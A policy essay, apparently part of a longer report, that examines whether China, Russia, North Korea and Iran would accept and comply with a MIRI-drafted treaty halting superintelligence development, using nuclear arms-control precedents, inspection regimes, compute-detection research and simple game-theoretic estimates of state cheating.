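China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both countries and several others ratify it. China has nevertheless been getting its stations in the treaty's monitoring network certified, Global Times (2025) reports, and it denies a US accusation that it conducted secret test explosions (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*).

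### "Unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible"

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits and said he wanted a better deal that included China.

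On the day the treaty expired, China refused to join nuclear disarmament talks. Its spokesman said that Chinese nuclear forces were on a "totally different scale" from those of the other two, according to The Sun Daily's *China will not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called the demand "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible" in November 2025 (CCTV+, *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk*, 2025). She repeated the refusal in almost the same words on 16 October 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported.

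Warhead estimates support her description. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reports SIPRI's totals, including retired warheads, for the other two.

| Country | Warheads, January 2026 | Multiple of China's total |
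|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 8.7 |
| United States | 5,042 | 8.1 |
| China | 620 | 1 |

China is narrowing the gap with the United States and Russia. Kristensen and Korda find that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though that would still be about a quarter of either country's usable stockpile, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. China now deploys a few dozen warheads at most, but The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* cites an analyst who thinks Beijing may want to match the 1,550 that New START allowed.

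### What changed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit between their countries in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They did not set any limits or describe steps towards them.

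Xi's statement repeated China's wish to see all nuclear weapons destroyed but left out its usual condition that America and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. China may be softening its position, but a short summit statement can leave things out for many reasons, and only a month earlier China's disarmament ambassador had called for "drastic and substantive reductions" in the largest arsenal (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)).

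That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether America will cut 2,000 of its own. If he was reporting a real exchange and not paraphrasing China's usual refusal, China would stop in return for American cuts. Those terms would fall short of parity, since a cut of 2,000 would still leave America with about five times as many warheads as China.

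Opinions of the new dialogue vary. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment to such talks, with clear orders to begin, would be a significant outcome. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have been holding nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

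The record so far supports the sceptics. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. On 25 November a Kremlin aide said the three foreign ministries would carry on the leaders' work and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian site Life.ru. No one is negotiating actual limits yet.

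### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Near parity? | Shared fear | Means of checking | Did the state deciding already have the weapon? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan, 1946 | No, only America had the bomb | Weak | International inspectors and managers on Soviet soil | No | Refused |
| Soviet Union, SALT and ABM, 1972 | Yes | Strong | Satellites | Yes | Joined |
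| China, NPT, 1992 | No | Moderate, about the bomb spreading | Inspections, mainly of states without the bomb | Yes | Joined after 24 years |
| China, test ban, 1996 | No | Moderate | Mainly seismic stations | Yes, and it had finished its tests | Signed, not ratified |
| China, three-way limits, 2026 | No | Acknowledged in a joint statement | None agreed | Yes | Refuses limits, agrees to talk |

States did not always need parity to join. China was far behind in 1992 and 1996, but neither treaty restricted the size of its arsenal. China has insisted on something closer to parity only when asked to limit its warheads. The second-to-last column fits MIRI's proposal worst, because every state in the table that joined already had the weapon.

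Five decisions by two countries are too few to prove a rule, and there are exceptions elsewhere. More than 180 countries have promised under the NPT never to have nuclear weapons. Many of them had an ally's protection or no realistic chance of building such weapons, so they are a poor guide to a superpower's behaviour.

Argentina and Brazil are a better comparison. They were regional rivals with secret nuclear programmes that could have led to bombs. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's secret uranium enrichment plants, and in 1991 they agreed to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate. They were roughly evenly matched, could inspect each other's facilities, and stopped before either had the weapon. But both had recently returned to civilian rule, and neither expected a bomb to make it the dominant power in the world.

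### Would a halt meet the same conditions?

China is much closer to America in AI models than in warheads, and even in computing power its disadvantage is fivefold, compared with eightfold in warheads. The 1972 freeze also shows that rivals can accept unequal numbers when each has an advantage elsewhere. The Soviet Union had more missiles, and America had the advantage in bombers. In a deal on AI, America's advantage could be its chips and unreleased models, and China's could be its factories and robots. But such a bargain is hard to defend at home. After the freeze, Congress demanded that any future treaty give America numbers no lower than the Soviet Union's.

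The nuclear record also complicates McGuire's advice to convince China that it has lost the AI race before offering it a deal. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 after catching up, while China, still far behind in warheads, has responded by building more. Gorbachev's concessions in 1987 do fit McGuire's argument. A government may be willing to stop when it expects to gain little by continuing, because it has either caught up or given up. It is probably least willing when it is slightly behind and catching up.

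Shared fear was slow to produce an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear arms control in 1946, even though atomic bombs had destroyed two cities the year before. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments saw how a war might start, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI, but no comparable crisis has frightened them and the Americans at the same time.

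Verification shaped what the superpowers were willing to limit. In the 1972 SALT agreements, they froze launchers partly because satellites could count silos and submarines, and left out warheads, which nobody could count from space. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are running an old model or training a new one. A halt would depend on distinguishing the two, so it would need closer monitoring than SALT did.

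### How far MIRI takes the comparison

MIRI cites nuclear treaties mainly to answer the objection that its proposal is unthinkable. Aaron Scher, first author of the draft agreement, told a seminar that governments had done things like those in the draft "to some extent", but that this did not make a treaty normal or easy (Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). The draft's inspection body resembles the international body that checks civil nuclear sites under the NPT, and the draft's export controls and emphasis on verification also have nuclear precedents.

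Scher also lists where the comparison fails. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. Bombs and power stations are fairly easy to tell apart, but a more useful AI is usually a more dangerous one. People already saw nuclear weapons as dangerous, but not everyone sees AI that way yet. People may also expect far more profit from AI than from anything governments have banned before.

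The last difference he lists favours a halt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. But a government that expects to control its superintelligence would see the technology much as Stalin saw the bomb.

MIRI finds non-proliferation in particular a misleading model. The NPT keeps nuclear weapons from spreading while the countries that have them go on improving them. The draft agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. A reader commenting on the same essay prefers the narrower goal and hopes America and China will keep advanced AI from everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

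History offers more support for a deal that restricts only other countries than for MIRI's proposal, which would also bind the United States and China. Washington and Moscow worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, years before they limited their own missiles, because they gave up little and the treaty would keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Chinese and American leaders might find a similar arrangement attractive. But if MIRI is right about the danger, such a treaty would not protect the world from the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

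### Banning something nobody has

The critics' best point is that the nuclear treaties rivals signed let them keep their weapons. The Soviet Union kept its missiles when it signed one in 1972, and China kept its bombs when it joined another in 1992. Moscow refused a treaty that would have denied it the bomb altogether. A halt would deny superintelligence to both America and China, so the closest precedent among the superpowers is the treaty Moscow refused.

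The difference also removes some obstacles, because nobody would have to give up a superintelligence and no army's war plans depend on one. Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on whether America should disarm before or after inspections began, a dispute that arose only because America already had bombs. Under a halt, the two sides would still argue about who registers chips first, but neither would have a superintelligence in the meantime.

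States have banned weapons before deploying them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had stationed any. The ABM Treaty went further and prohibited the development and testing of missile defences based in space, at sea or in the air. These bans were easier because the weapons looked expensive and of doubtful use, and most governments do not see advanced AI that way. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 to build defences that it prohibited.

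A limit of zero also avoids an arithmetic problem in the nuclear talks. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) describes how the goals of three powers conflict. If America wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while each of them wants as many as America, only zero satisfies all three. If America has 1,000, the other two want 1,000 each, so America wants 2,000. No nuclear power will give up all its warheads soon, but every country has zero superintelligences today. China's complaint about the size of the American arsenal therefore has no direct equivalent, though China could complain about American chips.

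A limit of zero makes cheating more frightening, however. After 1972 each superpower had so many missiles that the other could gain little by hiding a few dozen more. A state that honoured a halt would have no superintelligence of its own if a rival secretly built one. It might still have nuclear weapons, but they would help only if they could deter a country with a superintelligence. If they reduced the penalty for losing from 10 points to 2 in the simple game, the confidence a state needs in its rival at a 20% risk would fall from 40% to 29%.

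The advantage of starting from zero would disappear once one country built a superintelligence it could control. If America built one and then proposed a ban, China would be in the position the Soviet Union was in when Baruch made his offer, with even more reason to suspect that America meant to keep its superintelligence.

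## Whether China would accept inspection, and whether it would cheat

In 1972 satellites could count missile launchers, but a halt to AI development would need inspectors inside Chinese buildings. The United States is unlikely to sign without them. China would likewise want to send its own inspectors to America to confirm that American companies had stopped.

### What inspectors would see

| Demand in the draft agreement | Likely Chinese objection |
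|---|---|
| A register of every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | It would tell the Pentagon where China's computing power is |
| Inspectors, cameras and power meters in those data centres | They could expose company and military secrets |
| American interviews with Chinese AI researchers | Interviewers could recruit spies |
| Foreign auditors inside high-risk organisations | Former AI laboratories would have Americans on site permanently |
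| Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Citizens could report state secrets to a foreign government |

China's generals would probably worry most about the register. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into known sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily. Since the agreement permits attacks on data centres as a last resort, Chinese and American officers could each fairly call their own country's register a list of targets.

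The whistleblower clause may be harder for the Communist Party to accept. It would forbid China to punish anyone who, in good faith, told another member about hidden chips or banned research, and other members would have to offer that person and their family asylum. China's counter-espionage law, which it widened in 2023, covers passing national-security data to foreigners, so Beijing would have to order the Ministry of State Security not to pursue some informants.

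The draft makes some concessions to secrecy. A Chinese official could sit in on each interview, though few scientists would reveal a state project with an official present. China could reject individual inspectors for a challenge inspection, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. China would have 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

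China could also use its Council veto to block the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The veto makes MIRI's draft easier for China to sign, but it also makes a Chinese signature less reassuring to the United States.

### China's record with inspectors

China has admitted foreign inspectors for decades. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former weapons factories, and has since received hundreds of inspections. Many were at ordinary chemical plants or at sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical shells in the Second World War.

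The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some of China's civil nuclear sites. As a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which sites to offer. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force. This type of agreement gives the agency more information about a country's nuclear activities. China's version mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so the agency cannot use it to search for Chinese warheads.

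China has been less willing to open sites when someone accuses it of wrongdoing. In 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for investigating the origin of COVID-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. It has also refused limits on its nuclear warheads and the inspections those limits would need.

An incident in 1993 helps explain Chinese suspicion of inspections. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After several weeks China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The searchers did not find the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. A Chinese official who remembers the *Yinhe* might expect bad American intelligence to lead to challenge inspections.

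China therefore seems most comfortable with inspections that follow agreed rules, visit sites it has declared and exclude its armed forces. A halt could meet the first two conditions for most commercial data centres. It could not fully exclude the armed forces, because a military data centre can train a forbidden model as well as any other. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to checking AI inside weapons. The draft avoids some of that difficulty by leaving existing military AI alone.

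Beijing also cares who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She does want the two countries to share methods for testing models and reporting incidents. China would help write the rules under MIRI's draft, which answers her first objection. But she also says global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers, and that objection would apply to a council of two.

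China may prefer to report on itself through the United Nations (UN), but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

### Would America open its own data centres?

Chinese inspectors would have the same access in America that Americans demanded in China. As a precedent, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed for 13 years outside a privately owned missile plant in Utah, while Americans were stationed outside one at Votkinsk in Russia. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles coming out, but they could not enter the plants. A halt to superintelligence development would require much closer access.

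The United States has often protected itself from such access. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA has a national-security exemption. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect company secrets and defence research.

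Americans already worry about Chinese access to AI data centres. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, circulated in the White House, that found all the new American sites vulnerable to Chinese spying. According to Lawfare, a website on national-security law, the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, then shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. A Congress worried about Chinese equipment in these buildings would not readily admit Chinese inspectors.

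Technical methods could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Groups of chips training a model constantly send each other large updates, while groups running a finished model exchange much less data. Scher suggests connecting the groups with slow cables, so that they could answer users' questions but would be very inefficient at a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to read anyone's data. They could also rerun a small sample of a data centre's declared work on other chips to see whether the results matched.

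These methods are immature. Cankaya, another MIRI researcher, describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing private data in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but presents it as a working draft and asks experts to find the mistakes. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a halt would depend on people in the data centres, or on switching off chips that nobody could check.

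Friedman objects more broadly to a similar plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Even with good equipment, he argues, each government must trust the first declaration of chips, the people who interpret the evidence, and its rival's promise not to use inspections for spying. He is right that no inspection system removes the need for trust. But the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged inspectors despite their deep distrust, because each learned more than it would have without them.

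### Cheating as a calculation

Suppose China signs and then considers a secret project that would take three years. In the simple game, a state that races alone scores 4.5 if the risk of catastrophe is 5%. A state that keeps its promise scores 0. If other countries have a 30% chance each year of discovering the project, the chance that it stays hidden for all three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. They therefore have about a 66% chance of discovering it before it is finished.

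If the penalty for discovery is L, cheating scores 0.343 × 4.5 − 0.657 × L on average, which is above zero only if L is below 1.54/0.657, or about 2.35. A government that expected a larger penalty would do better to keep its promise.

The 30% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column shows the result if China dislikes the halt as much as it did in the earlier example, where being stuck in second place scored −5.

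| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance of staying hidden for three years | Cheating pays if the penalty is below | The same, if the halt itself scores −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| 30% | 34% | 2.35 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 3% | 0.1 | 5.3 |

Better detection and anything that slows a secret project both lower the penalty needed to deter cheating. At a 30% yearly chance of discovery, a five-year project is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.9, but a one-year project is worthwhile at penalties up to 10.5. Hidden chips are dangerous partly because they would shorten the project.

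The mildest likely penalty for getting caught cheating is that the agreement collapses and both countries race. At a 5% risk, an evenly matched race scores −5. That would deter a government content with the halt if the yearly chance of discovery is at least about 19%. It would not deter a government that scores the halt itself at −5, because discovery would leave it no worse off than under the halt. Only a harsher penalty, such as losing its chips or a military strike, could deter that government. Fair terms would therefore help prevent cheating as well as persuade governments to sign.

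Whether China believes superintelligence is dangerous matters even more for preventing cheating than whether inspectors would detect it. At a 20% risk, racing alone scores −12, so a secret project would be worse for China than the halt even if nobody ever found it. Inspections mainly guard against a government that signed while doubting the danger.

Inspections also help each government believe the other. At a 20% risk, and with the halt scoring −5, China needed to be 53% confident that America would stop. Suppose it starts at 45% and thinks it would have a 30% chance each year of exposing American cheating. If it inspects for a year and finds nothing, its confidence should rise to 54%. This is a reason to begin with declarations and inspections and impose the training limits a year or so later.

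### The Soviet biological-weapons programme

Biological weapons give critics of arms control a strong example. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological-weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat.

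The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention had no inspectors. Proof came mainly from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed that America was cheating too.

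The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and Pasechnik's defection. If such a programme had an even chance of staying hidden that long, the chance of discovery would be only about 4% a year. At that rate, a three-year AI project would have an 88% chance of staying hidden, and cheating would be worthwhile unless the penalty was above about 35. One programme is not enough to establish a rate, but it shows that a promise without inspection can be a poor deterrent.

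### What is easier to watch

MIRI replies that a large AI project needs far more conspicuous equipment than a germ laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory. Scher points out that one H100 uses about as much electricity as a home, so a cluster of 50,000 uses as much as a fair-sized town. He also estimates that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, and inspectors could track each chip from there.

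*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) largely supports him on big sites that nobody has tried to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. The paper cites a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that size. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

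Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. At the chip speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years, and 100,000 could complete it in under four months. A run that size would be a thousand times the legal cap and roughly a hundred times the training run for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

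Such a site could be disguised as an ordinary industrial building, where lorries could deliver equipment and workers could come and go without arousing suspicion. This would be easier than hiding it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but only under demanding conditions. An underground site would be easier to maintain than an underwater one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues warn that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect through inspections and supplier records.

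A hidden site would also need power, but China could supply it without connecting the site to the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate that much. The site would still need builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme without any promise of protection, so the whistleblower clause could do more to expose a hidden site than another satellite would.

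The chip supply is easier to control in most countries than in China. The three factories MIRI cites do not include the ones that make Huawei's chips, so inspectors would have to monitor those factories separately. Koopmanschap and Barten still think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today, because it would have to be so large and complex.

Chips made before the agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government that expected a treaty could hide some chips before inspections began. Tracking chips now would therefore make later cheating harder.

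The Soviet case resembles secret research more than secret data centres. Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, some aimed at secret projects. But a few scientists looking for a more efficient training method would leave little for inspectors to find. The yearly chance of discovery could plausibly be above 30% for a huge data centre and close to the Soviet 4% for a small research group.

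### What happens to a country that is caught

Detecting violations deters cheating only if a penalty follows, and the US-China agreement on commercial hacking is not an encouraging precedent. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had begun earlier. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and China denied it.

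The two sides could argue about it indefinitely. The promise covered theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying, though a company and an army can use the same stolen file, and neither side had a right to inspect anything. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told an American commission on China that he now hears less optimism about Chinese restraint, and that the Party seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology. A cap on training compute is much clearer than a rule about a hacker's motives, but the dispute still shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check.

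American penalties have also been uncertain. Hackers linked to Beijing broke into American phone networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign, which may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Trump administration paused its plans for sanctions in December 2025. A secret superintelligence project would alarm Washington far more than the phone hacking did, but a Chinese planner could still reasonably expect trade and other interests to reduce the penalty.

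The same hesitation could arise under the draft. The Council must agree unanimously that a violation has occurred before it can order a country to give up chips or call for sanctions, so China could block a finding against itself. The United States could still act alone, but then the main penalties would be American sanctions, sabotage or an attack on a nuclear power. An American president might hesitate to use the last two, and a Chinese leader would know that. Smaller automatic penalties, such as stopping chip deliveries to a country that refuses an inspection, would be more credible.

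### When companies and local officials disobey Beijing

China could also break the agreement without its leaders deciding to. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 treaty plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies on national regulators that are independent of politics and can shut down training runs or dissolve companies. In China no regulator is independent of the Communist Party. MIRI's draft asks only that each state give some agency the necessary powers, which is more realistic, but the agency would still have to enforce the rules against politically connected companies.

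Many of those friends are in local government. Local officials advance their careers through growth and investment, and an AI company or computing centre brings both. Anhui province has backed the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up cloud computing. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. They changed their behaviour when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed them.

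Bitcoin mining is an even closer parallel, because it also uses warehouses full of chips and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. By Cambridge University's estimates, the country's share of world mining fell from over two-fifths to almost nothing that summer, then returned to about a fifth within months as miners worked in secret. In 2023 a court gave a former city Party chief in Jiangxi a life sentence for bribery and for abusing his power to support a mining company, which included helping to disguise its electricity use. Beijing can severely punish officials who hide banned work, but it may take years to find them.

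An AI company could exploit similar protection. It might train many small models on smuggled chips, keeping each run below the 10²² FLOP that requires permission, and then combine the models into a stronger one. Its internal safety board could truthfully certify that each run was below the threshold. Moving chips into a few monitored sites would make this harder, as would having inspectors report directly to Beijing and the Coalition Technical Body instead of through the province.

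China's political system would help as well as hinder enforcement. The leadership can act very quickly when it cares about something. In 2020 regulators stopped the giant share sale of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. The Party also has committees inside many technology companies and research institutes. China's civil nuclear industry already combines Party-led regulators with IAEA inspections, and by most accounts its safety regulation is a success.

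Washington might struggle to tell a company that had disobeyed Beijing from a state project, and would have reason to suspect that Beijing was using the company as an excuse. The draft requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to stop it and report it. If Beijing reported a Chinese company before American intelligence found it, and let inspectors see the chips, Washington would have good evidence that China meant to keep the agreement. Beijing's explanation would be much harder to believe if American intelligence found the company first.

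## Russia, North Korea and Iran as possible holdouts

Russia, North Korea and Iran are the states most likely to stay out of a ban. All three are already under heavy sanctions, so they would lose less than most countries by not joining, and each has had disputes with the United States over a nuclear agreement. A state that never signs isn't subject to inspections and can continue AI research openly while the members stop.

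A holdout would also get much of the benefit of a halt. If America and China stopped, Russia and North Korea would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, whether or not they had signed. They therefore have a reason to demand concessions for joining, even if they fear superintelligence and have no hope of building one.

| | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it build frontier AI alone? | Not soon, because it cannot make advanced chips | No | No |
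| Could it shelter or acquire a project run by others? | Yes, it has power, scientists and a nuclear deterrent | It could steal a model and perhaps smuggle in chips | Hardly, while its conflict with America lasts |
| Likely price for joining | A Council seat, sanctions relief, chips | Sanctions relief, acceptance as a nuclear power | An end to blockade and sanctions, a promise of no more attacks |

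### Russia

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. In November 2025 its largest bank, Sber, published the weights of a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has about 700 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. Training such a model on only five trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft agreement would allow. Russian developers can therefore already train models at that limit, though the leading Chinese models probably took around ten times as much compute or more.

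To go much further, Russia would need chips it cannot make. Its factories are about two decades behind, and the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped supplying Russian chip designers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Smugglers supply some of the chips Russia lacks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. Such servers hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900 H100s or similar chips. At the speeds the draft assumes, that many H100s could reach the legal cap in about 32 hours. A run a thousand times larger would take them more than three and a half years.

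Electricity should be less of a problem. In Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin called energy Russia's advantage in AI, according to Sputnik's *普京：俄罗斯在人工智能领域具有全球优势* (2026) ("Putin: Russia has a global advantage in AI"). A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about a thousandth of Russia's average electricity output. People and money are scarcer. Russia's digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) write in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's and that sanctions keep most Russian businesses out of Western trade.

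After meeting Trump and Xi on 19 November 2026, Putin said the three had discussed AI and broadly agreed that some uses needed attention to prevent security threats, according to RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026) ("Putin calls safety the main condition for developing AI"). But the four points the leaders put in writing, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full, do not mention AI. Putin also said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit, RT reports, he promoted Russian expertise in AI and offered to share it with partners.

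A week later, Putin told Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow that Russia should define which actions an AI may not take without a human, according to Life.ru. He also opposed "excessive bans" and attempts to block the technology (Vesti, *Путин призвал не вводить избыточные запреты при развитии ИИ в России*, 2026, "Putin urges against excessive bans in developing AI in Russia"). He said Russia would keep relying on its own foundation models and must itself control their safety and behaviour (RT). A government with that policy seems unlikely to let American and Chinese inspectors approve its training runs.

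One of Putin's remarks is more encouraging. He used to say that whoever monopolised AI would be master of the world, but at the conference he said even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("Putin revises his words about the 'master of the world' in AI"). If Putin now expects less from winning, he has less reason to race, though he also has good reason to play down the benefits of winning because Russia is losing.

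Russia's treaty record suggests that it could join a halt and later stop inspections over a dispute unrelated to AI. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped accepting inspections and exchanging data, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads, and American officials later judged that it had not gone far above them. If Russia did the same under a halt, the other members would struggle to tell whether it was complying, because satellites could not replace the inspectors.

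Russia would probably ask for equal status first. The earlier treaty text, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Russia a designated council seat. MIRI's later draft does not, but a seat under it would be more valuable because it would come with a veto.

### North Korea

North Korea shows how a state can leave a treaty and keep what it built. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, and suspended that withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, arguing that it owed only one more day's notice because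 it had served the rest a decade earlier. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

North Korea kept part of the bargain. It kept the inspected reactor frozen for as long as it received compensation, but it cheated where there was no monitoring.

North Korea has no advanced chip industry and few AI researchers compared with the leading countries. Kim Jong Un is interested in AI's military uses and told officials in September 2025 to prioritize AI for drones. He might have the money for a larger effort. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the draft's prices, that would buy 48,000 H100s, enough to complete a run a thousand times the legal cap in about eight months. The chips would need roughly 62 megawatts, around 2% of the country's average electricity supply by South Korean estimates.

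A holdout would find it hard to get 48,000 chips into the country unnoticed and then to find people who could use them. Stealing a finished model would be easier, and downloading an open-weight one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would be easier still. The holdout could then ignore the draft's limits on further training.

### Iran

Iran is the weakest candidate of the three, and a foreign laboratory looking for a refuge would do better almost anywhere else. According to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the war between the United States and Iran has reached a stalemate, with each side maintaining a blockade near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had power cuts before the war, and its enemies have shown that they can bomb well-protected sites there.

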